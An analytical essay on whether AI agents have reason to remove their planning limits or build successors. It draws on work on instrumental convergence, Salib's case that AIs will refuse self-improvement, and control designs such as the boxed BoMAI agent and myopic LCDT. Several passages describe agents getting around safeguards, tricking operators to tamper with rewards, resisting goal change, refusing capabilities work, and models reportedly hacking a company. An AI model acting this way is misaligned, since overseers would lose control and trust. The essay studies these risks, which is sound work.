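Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Every agent would have a reason to press a magic button that immediately achieved one of the presser's goals, whatever those goals were.

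Philosophers used this kind of argument long before anyone applied it to AI. John Rawls argued that any reasonable person would want certain goods, whatever their idea of a good life. In Sharadin's reconstruction of Bostrom's version, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal, and an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goal. Almost any superintelligent agent therefore has a reason to acquire such resources. The argument is valid, but nobody can assess its claim about resources without an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, which he calls probabilistic and fit-based, and argues that both undermine the alarming conclusion.

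On one natural definition, an action promotes a goal if it makes the agent better off with respect to that goal, so whether it does depends on what the action is compared with. Buying the planning upgrade leaves the agent 9 better off than doing nothing, 6 better off than taking the small job, and 1 worse off than taking the large job at once. For predicting behaviour, the comparison that matters is with what the agent would otherwise do. Someone who says that planning depth promotes almost any goal may be comparing it only with doing nothing.

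Even if an action promotes a goal, the reason to take it may be weak. An agent can have reasons for several incompatible actions, just as a person in light rain has a reason to put up an umbrella and a reason to keep both hands free.

### When the claim predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the convergence claim. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. At any position in the tree, there is a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. Roughly, the agent has more power when that set is larger.

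Tarsney also assumes that an agent's goals are drawn at random, but drops Gallow's condition that the values of different outcomes are independent. He requires only that the draw favour no outcome in advance, rule out no region of possible utility functions, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. He calls a goal strictly convergent if an agent drawn this way, choosing between any two options, is more likely to take the one that ranks higher by that goal. The goal is absolutely convergent if the agent takes that option with probability 1.

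Some forms of power are convergent by this definition. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent chooses the first with probability 1.

Gallow regards results of this kind as uninteresting because an ability is never bad to have if the agent gives up nothing to get it, and the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk to reach it.

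Tarsney also applies this to cognition, treating a self-improvement that lets an agent extract more from its existing evidence as a form of free information. The agent can always ignore what it learns and act as before, so the set of lotteries open to it never shrinks. By this reasoning, a free deeper search could never hurt an agent that could disregard the result. The upgrade in the two-jobs example is not free, and the agent cannot easily disregard it because the new planner makes the next decision. Tarsney also assumes the agent is certain that its utilities will stay the same and that it will keep maximising expected utility. An agent about to replace its planner may have reason to doubt this.

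Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney says that options will rarely if ever line up so neatly. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could be convergent in his sense. His proof uses a choice between two abilities. With four possible outcomes, one ability lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest. The better choice depends on what the agent's goals are like:

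| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent might have to choose between a deeper planner and something else, such as a bigger budget. The planner might be more useful for avoiding a rare disaster, and the budget for securing one particular success. Nobody could predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

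Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximiser would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. The claim may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many compete and where seeking power is risky and closes off other desirable options. Bostrom's view is similar, since he reserves his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for an agent that could become the first superintelligence. If a planning bound were the main thing keeping an agent from near-absolute power, Tarsney's reasoning would imply that the agent had a strong incentive to remove it.

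### The premises in dispute

Premise 6 of the argument for removing a planning bound is that the earlier premises hold for a wide range of goals and situations. Gallow rejects this premise for agents with random desires. Sharadin writes about extreme resources, not planning, but he would presumably reject it too, on either of the accounts of promotion he considers. Tarsney accepts a narrower version, for improvements that require giving up little or nothing and for agents within reach of near-absolute power.

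Thorstad mainly objects to premise 5, that the agent, by its own calculations, ranks removing the bound above its other options. He and Gallow both deny that this follows from the usefulness of better planning. Thorstad's point about degree also weakens steps 8 and 9, in which the agent treats whatever protects the bound as an obstacle and looks for ways around it. An agent with a slight reason to plan further might not think a safeguard was worth the effort of getting past.

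Under all four positions, some agents could have good reason to remove a planning bound. One example is an agent that would take the small job without the upgrade, can tell that the upgrade leads to the large one, and values nothing that the upgrade would damage. Anyone who predicts that a particular agent will try to remove its bound therefore has to show what it would do with the bound in place, what it would lose by removing it, and what else it values.

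## The case that an agent would have reason to refuse enhancement

The argument for removing a planning bound assumes, in premise 3, that the agent's successor would pursue the same goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an agent usually could not count on this. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. His argument has four steps:

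1. A more capable successor may not share the agent's goals.
2. If it does not, it will compete with the agent for resources and probably win.
3. Aligning the successor, meaning getting it to pursue the agent's goals, is about as hard for the agent as aligning AI is for people.
4. An agent that understands this will therefore hold back until it can align its successor.

Salib applies the standard case for fearing advanced AI to an AI system that is considering building a better one. He assumes that case is sound, so someone who expects alignment to be easy has no reason to accept his conclusion. But anyone who thinks people should fear a more capable AI has to explain why an AI system should not fear it as well.

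### Why copying the objective is not enough

An AI system seems to have one advantage over people here, because human values are hard to write down, but a trained system could copy its objective function, the formula that scored it during training, into its successor. Salib uses the example of an AI system that makes paper clips to explain why this would not be enough.

The formula probably credits the system only for clips it makes itself, since the system would learn very little from a formula that rewarded it whenever anyone made a clip. A successor with its own copy of the formula would get credit only for its own clips, so the two systems would compete for metal. The first system could avoid this by sharing a single running objective with the successor, or by retraining itself instead of creating a successor.

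Even then, the system may not care about the objective. A system in training can come to value something that merely accompanies reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution did not change that. Salib also cites the agent that Thorstad mentions, which learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves.

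Suppose the paper clip system earned its reward by bending metal and learned to value bending. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster, so it earns more reward and learns to value casting. It scores higher on the objective function, but by the first system's standards it is wasting metal. The risk is hard to avoid, because making a successor more capable involves letting it find new strategies.

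Salib thinks such mismatches are the likely result of training. Many things correlate with reward, so a learner will probably find one of them first and build on it. Concrete aims like bending metal are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. The first system can't solve the problem by copying its learned goals, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form it can't interpret. Copying the whole system exactly would avoid retraining, but if the original wants to be the one bending metal, each copy will want that role too and become a competitor.

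*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an online essay, urges AI systems not to help build more capable ones. One reader objects that an AI system knows more about its own construction than people know about theirs. The reader expects that a system as good at research as a top human could improve itself while mostly keeping its values. It could run, study and change both itself and the process that made it, since both would be programs. Reusing the methods that produced it would also tend to produce similar systems. If this is right, step 3 fails, because aligning a successor would be easier for the system than aligning AI is for people.

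### Which ability comes first

Whether a system holds back depends, according to Salib, on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. He rates how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be for people:

| Order of abilities | What the system does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
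| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it has all three abilities | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Orders in which alignment comes early are dangerous because the system aligns its successors to its own goals, which may conflict with human ones.

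Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because systems will usually solve easier problems first. To see the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs that knowledge and the ability to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

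He also argues that the worst orders would be less alarming if they turned out to be likely. If systems learned to align their successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should solve alignment soon. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as for AI systems, which the reader of the online essay denies.

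Another gap is that an agent may see a risk and still have reason to take it. In the example of the two jobs, suppose the agent would otherwise take the small job, worth 3, and thinks its successor will share its goal with probability p. If the successor does, the upgrade is worth 9. If not, the agent has paid 1 for nothing. The upgrade is the better choice when

9p − (1 − p) > 3

which means when p is above 0.4. If a successor with other goals would also do damage that the agent counts as a loss of 100, p has to be above about 0.95. How cautious an agent should be therefore depends on how much it has to lose by its own standards. Another reader of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that early AI systems might prefer to gamble if they expect their developers to discard them.

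Competition could also push a system to take the risk, because if it refuses, a rival company's AI may go ahead. Salib expects AI systems to handle this pressure better than people do, because they might be able to show one another their code and there would be very few of them at first. One commenter on the essay reports a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the results. This is weak evidence about AI systems if people played the AIs, as they do in most such exercises.

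### Gans's economic model

The economist Gans (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper models a world in which people differ in strength and anyone can take everything a weaker person has. An AI system that makes paper clips starts with no strength and can spend resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the system keeps going until it is the strongest agent and owns everything.

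Gans then assumes that the system can't strengthen itself and can gain power only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in accumulating it. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paper clip system and would take its resources. The paper clip system would then have no clips, whereas it would have some if it left the specialist off, so it never switches the specialist on. Designing the specialist to hand over its gains might not help, because the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power for its task and might keep spending resources to get more.

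The paper clip system switches on research AIs, which look for better ways to make clips and cannot seize anything. Gans's result therefore gives an agent reason to refuse a rival for power, but not better thinking in general. A deeper planner that only made better use of existing resources would be more like the research AIs that the system switches on.

Salib says the model depends on two strong assumptions: that an AI system can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in accumulating power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem. Gans acknowledges that his result depends on using separate systems. If a system can improve as a single agent and commit its later self to its original goals, then in the model, it again takes everything. An agent that raises its own search depth is improving as a single agent, so Gans's reason for refusal would apply only if the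 deeper search changed its goals.

### Deeper search without retraining

According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), whether a system stays aligned as its capabilities improve depends on how the improvement happens, for example through retraining or scaling up cognitive resources. Salib's main worry is about retraining, which raising the search depth doesn't require. In HaM-World, an operator can raise it by editing one number, without introducing new rewards from which the system could learn the wrong goal.

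The closest case Salib discusses is a system that improves only its hardware, so that it runs faster. He calls this relatively limited and low-risk. It could require many actions in the real world, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people a better chance of noticing. He adds that speed alone might change a system's goals. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would struggle to deal with slow physical objects, and its priorities might diverge from the original person's. Editing a depth setting requires no factory, so people might not notice it, but greater depth could conceivably affect a system's priorities, as greater speed might.

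Some readers objected that a system could modify itself gradually instead of building a successor. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that this carries the same risk, because a version with new goals would not want to change back. A deeper planner with new goals would likewise have no reason to restore its old search depth. But Salib's reply doesn't explain how deeper search would give the planner new goals.

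This could happen through the edge estimate. Suppose the operator has not authorised the large job. The agent's reward for each step counts only payments, but its edge estimate comes from training in which people penalised unauthorised work. The estimate assigns −5 to the position two steps into the large job. At depth 2, the large job scores 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, so the agent takes the small job. At depth 4, the search applies the edge estimate only at the end of the large job, where it is zero, so the large job scores 10 and the agent takes it.

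If the agent's goal is only to earn money, the −5 was a mistake, and deeper search corrected it. If its goal includes doing only authorised work, and the edge estimate was the only part of the planner that reflected this, deeper search removed part of the goal without changing any weights. An agent with the second goal has reason to refuse the extra depth, or to add the penalty to its step-by-step rewards first. Salib's argument can therefore apply to a planner whose edge estimate contains part of its goal. The argument is much weaker for a chess program, which counts a checkmate as a win at any depth.

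### Whether an agent must want to keep its goals

Salib's argument works only if the agent cares, when it decides, whether its successor will share its goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this plausible with the example of a brain implant that would raise people's IQ but that few would accept, because it would also make them want to kill their loved ones.

Rhyss, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. A critic in the online discussion of the paper gives a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press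 it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she doesn't fail on either day to pursue a goal she has at the time.

The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will leave it unfinished. Rhyss, Ward and Semler answer that by the time she fails to finish the wall, she has given up the goal, so she is not failing to achieve something she wants. The critic thinks this misses the point, because her irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means to her goal, regardless of when the failure comes.

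The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that judges future outcomes by its present goal, as a maximiser usually does. Such an agent gives a low score to any future in which it stops pursuing that goal. Formal work on self-modification supports this for perfect maximisers, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that imperfect ones can lose their alignment exponentially as they modify themselves.

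Rhyss agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that abandoning it is not irrational. If Rhyss is right, an agent may refuse enhancement to protect its goals, but rationality alone doesn't require it to. Salib would need some other reason to expect AI systems to protect their goals, such as evidence about how training shapes them. The timing problem doesn't affect cases in which the successor is a separate system. If a successor takes a paper clip system's metal, the original system still has the goal of making clips but fails to achieve it.

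Another participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that plans even two steps ahead has reason to keep its goal, because changing it in the first step could make the second step go badly. But planning two steps ahead does not always reveal the harm. In the example of the two jobs, a successor that still wants money would start the large job, which pays nothing in its first three steps. A successor that had lost interest in money would also earn nothing. Even if the depth-2 planner predicted both correctly, it would score the upgrade at −1 in either case, unless its edge estimate differed between the two successors. A tight planning limit can therefore keep an agent from seeing the risk that, on Salib's account, would lead it to refuse the upgrade.

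### The predicted plateau

Salib predicts that AI progress will level off for a time once systems reach roughly the level of an average human, "at least if the AIs have any say". Systems at that level would understand the risk but could not yet align a successor. The pause would last until they could, which might take a long time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also unsure whether alignment can be solved in a future where AI systems fully build their own successors, calling this "something we are least certain about", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

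Progress has not obviously slowed in the way Salib predicts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On the scale used, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI collaborates with people or leads in more than 90 per cent of the work. At the top of the scale, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic said Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

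The figures come from the company's own records, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Even if the figures are accurate, they are a weak test of Salib's prediction, which concerns what AI systems would choose for the sake of their own goals. A system that carries out tasks for a supervisor hasn't made that choice. Developers can also train systems not to refuse, as *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* acknowledges. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, but this doesn't measure how often Claude itself declined to do something.

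A slowdown would be hard to interpret for similar reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI made that decision, so the pause is not evidence that its models were reluctant to build successors.

The figures do raise a problem for some of Salib's evidence. He treats GPT-4's ability to explain the risk as a sign that AI systems will see the risk before they can improve themselves. Later models can presumably explain it too, yet they help to build their successors. Explaining a risk to others may not show that a system would treat it as a threat to its own goals, in which case GPT-4's explanations do little to support his preferred order. Alternatively, these systems might hold back if human direction and training didn't prevent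 it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to observe a system that had its own goals and was free to decide whether to improve itself.

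## The case that the incentive depends on where the bound sits

A fourth view is that whether an agent has reason to remove a planning bound depends mostly on where the bound sits, which could be in the agent's objective, search procedure, hardware, training feedback or model of the world. The agent has reason to remove a bound that hinders it from reaching its goal, but not one that is part of the goal, because it places no value on outcomes beyond that bound.

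An agent's values can give it a reason to stay as it is. Omohundro, for example, proposed AI systems whose values would confine them to particular hardware. An agent whose objective covers only a short horizon has a weaker reason to stay as it is, since planning further ahead would neither help nor harm its goal.

### Five places for the bound

| Where the bound sits | Would removing it serve the agent's goal? | Could the agent represent that it would? |
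|---|---|---|
| Objective | No, because a longer objective is a different goal | There is no benefit to represent |
| Search procedure | Yes, if later steps matter and the edge estimate is poor | Only if the edge estimate, or something else in the agent, puts a value on deeper search |
| Hardware or runtime | Yes, if later steps matter and the edge estimate is poor | Possibly from experience, if longer searches have given better results |
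| Training feedback | It depends on whether the agent learned a short-term goal or only short-term habits | Only if it has a long-term goal and some way of planning for it |
| World model | Yes, if the events that the model leaves out matter to the goal | Not from the faulty model alone, though surprises could reveal the gap |

An agent whose objective counts rewards only through the second step could change either its planner or its objective. A deeper planner would choose the same actions, so the agent would gain nothing from it. A longer objective would make the agent's later self work for rewards that the present agent does not count. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an idealised agent never chooses to modify its utility function or discount factor if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current standards.

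The proof depends on the agent judging the future by the goal it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) contrasts this with a "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by the utility function it will have after the change. Suppose an agent with a two-step objective could use one step and pay 1 to change its objective to count every payment in the task. After the change, it would take the large job, which pays 10 in the fifth step. This is worth −1 under the present objective, which doesn't count the fifth step, and 9 under the new one. A hedonistic agent would therefore have reason to remove the bound from its objective.

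A bound in the search procedure does not change the goal, so the agent in the original example gains 6 from the upgrade. The agent may still fail to see this, because its edge estimate of zero omits both the value of the large job and the value of a planner that would choose it.

A runtime bound reduces the agent's reward just as much, but the agent can discover this more easily. If its searches sometimes run longer and it gets more reward when they do, it can learn that computing time is worth having without planning past the second step.

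Short-sighted training feedback can produce different kinds of agent. One may have learned to value only quick results, which makes the bound part of its goal. Another may value distant results but have learned habits that bring quick ones, so it would benefit from better planning. Designers often cannot tell from behaviour which kind they have, so they may not know whether they have removed the incentive to remove the limit.

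A faulty world model can make a bound look harmless to the agent. If the model predicts that nothing happens after the second step, searching to the fourth step only adds two zeros. The model can also leave out the agent itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* describes an "ignorant" agent, which predicts the future as though changes to itself had no effect. Such an agent expects to lose 1 by taking the planning upgrade and to gain nothing. An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if its world model includes self-modification, as long as it chooses as if the model did not.

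### The two jobs with a short objective

Suppose the agent's objective counts only payments in the first two steps. The small job is still worth 3, but the large job is now worth 0 because its payment comes in the fourth step. If the agent buys the upgrade, it gets −1 + 3 = 2 by then taking the small job, or −1 by taking the large one. Deeper search changes none of these figures, so the agent refuses the upgrade. An edge estimate of zero is correct for this objective.

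If the upgrade took no time or resources, the agent would get 3 with or without it and would have no preference. A short objective horizon therefore gives an agent no reason to defend its planning bound against someone who wants to remove it.

A longer horizon does not bring the incentive back at once, since an upgrade uses up time that the agent could have spent earning. Let H be the objective horizon, k the number of steps the upgrade takes, and c its cost. The upgrade serves the agent's goal when

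W(H − k) − c > B(H)

where B is what the agent would earn within a given number of steps with its present planner, and W is what it would earn with the new one. In the example, k and c are both 1. With a horizon of 4, the agent misses a job worth 10 and would benefit from planning better. But after the upgrade only three steps would remain, the payment of 10 would fall just outside the horizon, and the agent would end up with 2. The upgrade becomes worth buying only when the horizon reaches 5.

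The incentive can also return at the original horizon of 2. Suppose the upgrade reveals a third job, which pays 5 in the second step. Buying the upgrade and taking that job is worth −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than the small job is worth. Extra depth alone could not reveal this job, because a depth-2 search already reaches the second step. But an upgrade may also let a planner consider more options at each step or predict their results more accurately, and those improvements can produce gains within a short horizon.

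A short objective horizon therefore reduces the incentive but does not remove it. The remaining incentive depends on how much the agent can do within that horizon. If an objective covered one hour, the agent could still have thousands of decisions to make, and if it planned only ten of them ahead, it could have good reason to plan further. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online essay, describes a similar problem with limiting an AI system to a fixed time horizon. If the horizon is too short, the system may be too incompetent to be useful, and if it is too long, the system may have reason to deceive people. The essay says that nobody knows how to estimate the right length.

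### A graphical test for the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check for an incentive by drawing the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility, and other features of the situation, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision means the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a utility node. Researchers still use these diagrams, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

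An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer would like to control attendance and to prevent students from falling ill, but the decision affects only attendance, so the lecturer has a control incentive only on attendance. An older definition required only that control be useful. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so.

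Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if some alternative decision d satisfies the following condition under every optimal policy:

expected utility with X set as d would have set it ≠ expected utility

Everything else stays as the agent's actual decision made it. The comparison therefore isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. Without that path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility.

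To apply this to planning depth, let the decision be whether to buy the upgrade. Buying it raises the planning depth, which affects the later choice of job, which affects the payments:

decision → planning depth → later choice of job → payments

The later choice is also a decision, so it has to become an ordinary node with a fixed rule for how depth leads to a choice. The path then runs through planning depth, and an incentive is possible. Whether there actually is one depends on the numbers:

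| Agent | Best decision | Utility | Utility with planning depth as the other decision would leave it | Incentive on planning depth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every payment, would otherwise take the small job | Upgrade | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Counts every payment, has a good edge estimate | No upgrade | 10 | 10 | No |
| Counts two steps | No upgrade | 3 | 3 | No |
| Counts two steps, upgrade reveals the job that pays 5 | Upgrade | 4 | 2 | Yes |

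All four agents have the same path in their diagrams, which explains why a short objective horizon can fail to remove the incentive. The short horizon deletes the arrows that lead to later payments, but planning depth can still affect an early choice, and so an early payment.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what. They also say these diagrams are hard to use when causal relationships change over time. This is a serious limitation here, since the upgrade changes how the agent's later choices depend on its situation.

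The definition also assumes optimal policies. A path through planning depth shows that more depth could serve the goal, but not that a depth-2 planner would notice this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a related definition that is closer to the ordinary meaning of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to influence something if it would have been content to act differently had the same effect been guaranteed anyway. An agent that buys the upgrade, but would not have bought it if an operator had been about to deepen its search for free, intends to increase its planning depth.

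An agent can also remove a bound by accident, without any incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that instrumental control incentives exclude side effects, and adopts a broader definition that includes them. For example, an agent whose search is limited by memory might clear some memory to store data for its task, which would also let the search run deeper.

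### Ways to cut the path

Designers can break the path from the decision to utility at any of its arrows, or in the agent's own model of the situation:

- They can stop the agent's actions from affecting its planning depth, for example by locking the setting.
- They can stop planning depth from affecting later choices, for example by having a person or a separate program make them.
- They can stop later choices from affecting the agent's utility, by choosing an objective that does not count their results.
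- They can leave the path in place but have the agent decide as though it were not there.

A lock removes the control incentive only while it works, which is Yudkowsky's objection to relying on a block alone.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate a change of objective with a system that recommends posts to users. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it has an incentive to change users' opinions, because people with stronger emotions may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, but choosing suitable posts still would.

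The same method would work for planning depth. A separate model could score the agent on what a depth-2 planner would earn from whatever position the agent reached. If the agent bought the upgrade, its score would be −1 + 3 = 2, whatever job it took afterward. It would have no reason to buy the upgrade, but it would also get no credit for planning well, which might be the reason for building a better planner.

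When an agent's objective covers only the current step, nothing that happens later can affect its utility. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An agent trained this way has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step but on none after it, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner can have incentives on every later state and reward. An upgrade that takes effect in a later step would therefore be useless to the first agent. But if the overseer can see the agent's planning depth and approves of a higher setting, raising the depth increases the agent's utility within the same step, so the agent has reason to do it.

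### The boxed agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short-term objective with a physical barrier. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode only.

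BoMAI's computer and the operator are in a sealed room. Pressing the button to open the door first ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it cares about. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe this as an exception to Omohundro's claim that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power.

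The diagram of this set-up has no path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards. But BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and may get it wrong. It might come to believe that its true reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that alters the number. If nobody had ever altered the memory, BoMAI's experience would not contradict this theory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee good behaviour from an agent in that situation.

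The proposed solution is to make BoMAI favour world models that need little memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so a small β favours models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who takes over for some whole episodes, but less and less often. They also prove that BoMAI eventually settles on models in which its actions cannot earn reward through the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

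The first result assumes that BoMAI initially gives some probability to the true model of its environment and to the mentor's true way of acting. The second assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with an outside route to reward needs more memory than the true model, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is modest. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simple simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. The results also apply only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect BoMAI to be safe before then.

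BoMAI plans optimally within each episode according to its model, so it has no planning bound to remove. A practical version would have one, and the room would eliminate only some of the agent's reasons to remove the bound. If the operator had to fetch a better planner from outside, it would arrive after the episode ended, too late to increase the agent's reward. But the computer is inside the room, so an agent that could alter its own search during the episode, or persuade the operator to alter it, might earn more reward before the door opened. The design does not rule this out, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that any power BoMAI sought would be limited to the room.

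BoMAI would be of limited use even if someone could build it. It can offer advice, but it has no reason to carry a project from one episode to the next. If a task needs human judgement, each episode also requires an operator in the room. BoMAI's reward depends on what the operator believes, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a later episode to ask for the best case against an earlier answer. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", because it must consider an enormous number of possible worlds.

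### An agent that ignores its influence on its later self

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes changing how the agent decides while leaving its objective alone. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best expected effects. Under the essay's variant, "lonely" CDT or LCDT, the agent first edits its causal model by cutting the last link in every path from its present decision to another agent's decision. Its own future decisions count as another agent's. It then assumes these decisions follow a fixed probability distribution, whatever it does now.

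In the example of the two jobs, an LCDT agent expects to make the same later choice with or without the upgrade. If it gives probability q to choosing the large job, it scores the upgrade at

−1 + q × (score of large job) + (1 − q) × (score of small job)

A weighted average is never higher than the larger of the two scores, so taking the better-looking job at once always scores higher than upgrading. If the agent knows the jobs' true values, the upgrade scores at most 9, while the large job scores 10. If its edge estimate is zero, the upgrade scores at most 2, while the small job scores 3.

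The agent may know that a deeper planner would choose differently. In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Evan Hubinger says that an LCDT agent is aware of the causal links it cuts but ignores them when it decides. He argues that it would not switch to another decision rule, because it could never believe, for the purpose of a decision, that modifying itself would achieve anything.

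The indifference disappears if the agent can take even one later decision into account. The essay considers a version that cuts the links only after they have passed through one other decision. That version modifies itself in all the essay's test problems that allow self-modification, except a simple one in which the agent only has to imitate a person.

LCDT also relies on the agent's model to mark which parts of the world are agents. The guarantee fails if the model represents a person as a mass of small mechanisms, none of them marked as an agent. It would also fail for a deeper planner that the model represented as ordinary software. An LCDT agent that could build such a planner and have it do the large job directly would have as much reason to do so as any other agent.

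LCDT severely limits an agent's usefulness. An LCDT agent would not even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion, points out that if a person decides the agent's reward, it rates every course of action as equally good. He also expects it to be very poor at tasks that require many-step plans.

The large job shows why. Suppose the agent has to decide at each of the three later steps whether to carry on, and its fixed guess is that it will do so with probability ½ each time. It then values starting the large job at 10 × ⅛ = 1.25 and takes the small job, however deeply it can search. It would start the large job only if its guess for each step were above about 67 per cent. The essay therefore recommends LCDT mainly for agents that imitate or simulate other systems, which they can do without influencing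 anyone.

Joe Collman raises a further problem in the discussion: an LCDT agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes its later decisions will be the same regardless. Hubinger accepts this, but replies that such an agent would do the same during training, where its developers could see the fault and correct it. An LCDT agent would have no more reason to protect a planning bound than to protect itself, so it would have a reason to remove the bound if doing so happened to free some disk space.

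## Is more planning always worth having?

The argument for removing a planning bound assumes that deeper planning leads to better decisions for most goals and situations. The best formal support for this assumption is a theorem about information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Bostrom's remark that free information never has negative value in standard models is based on this theorem.

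### Good's theorem

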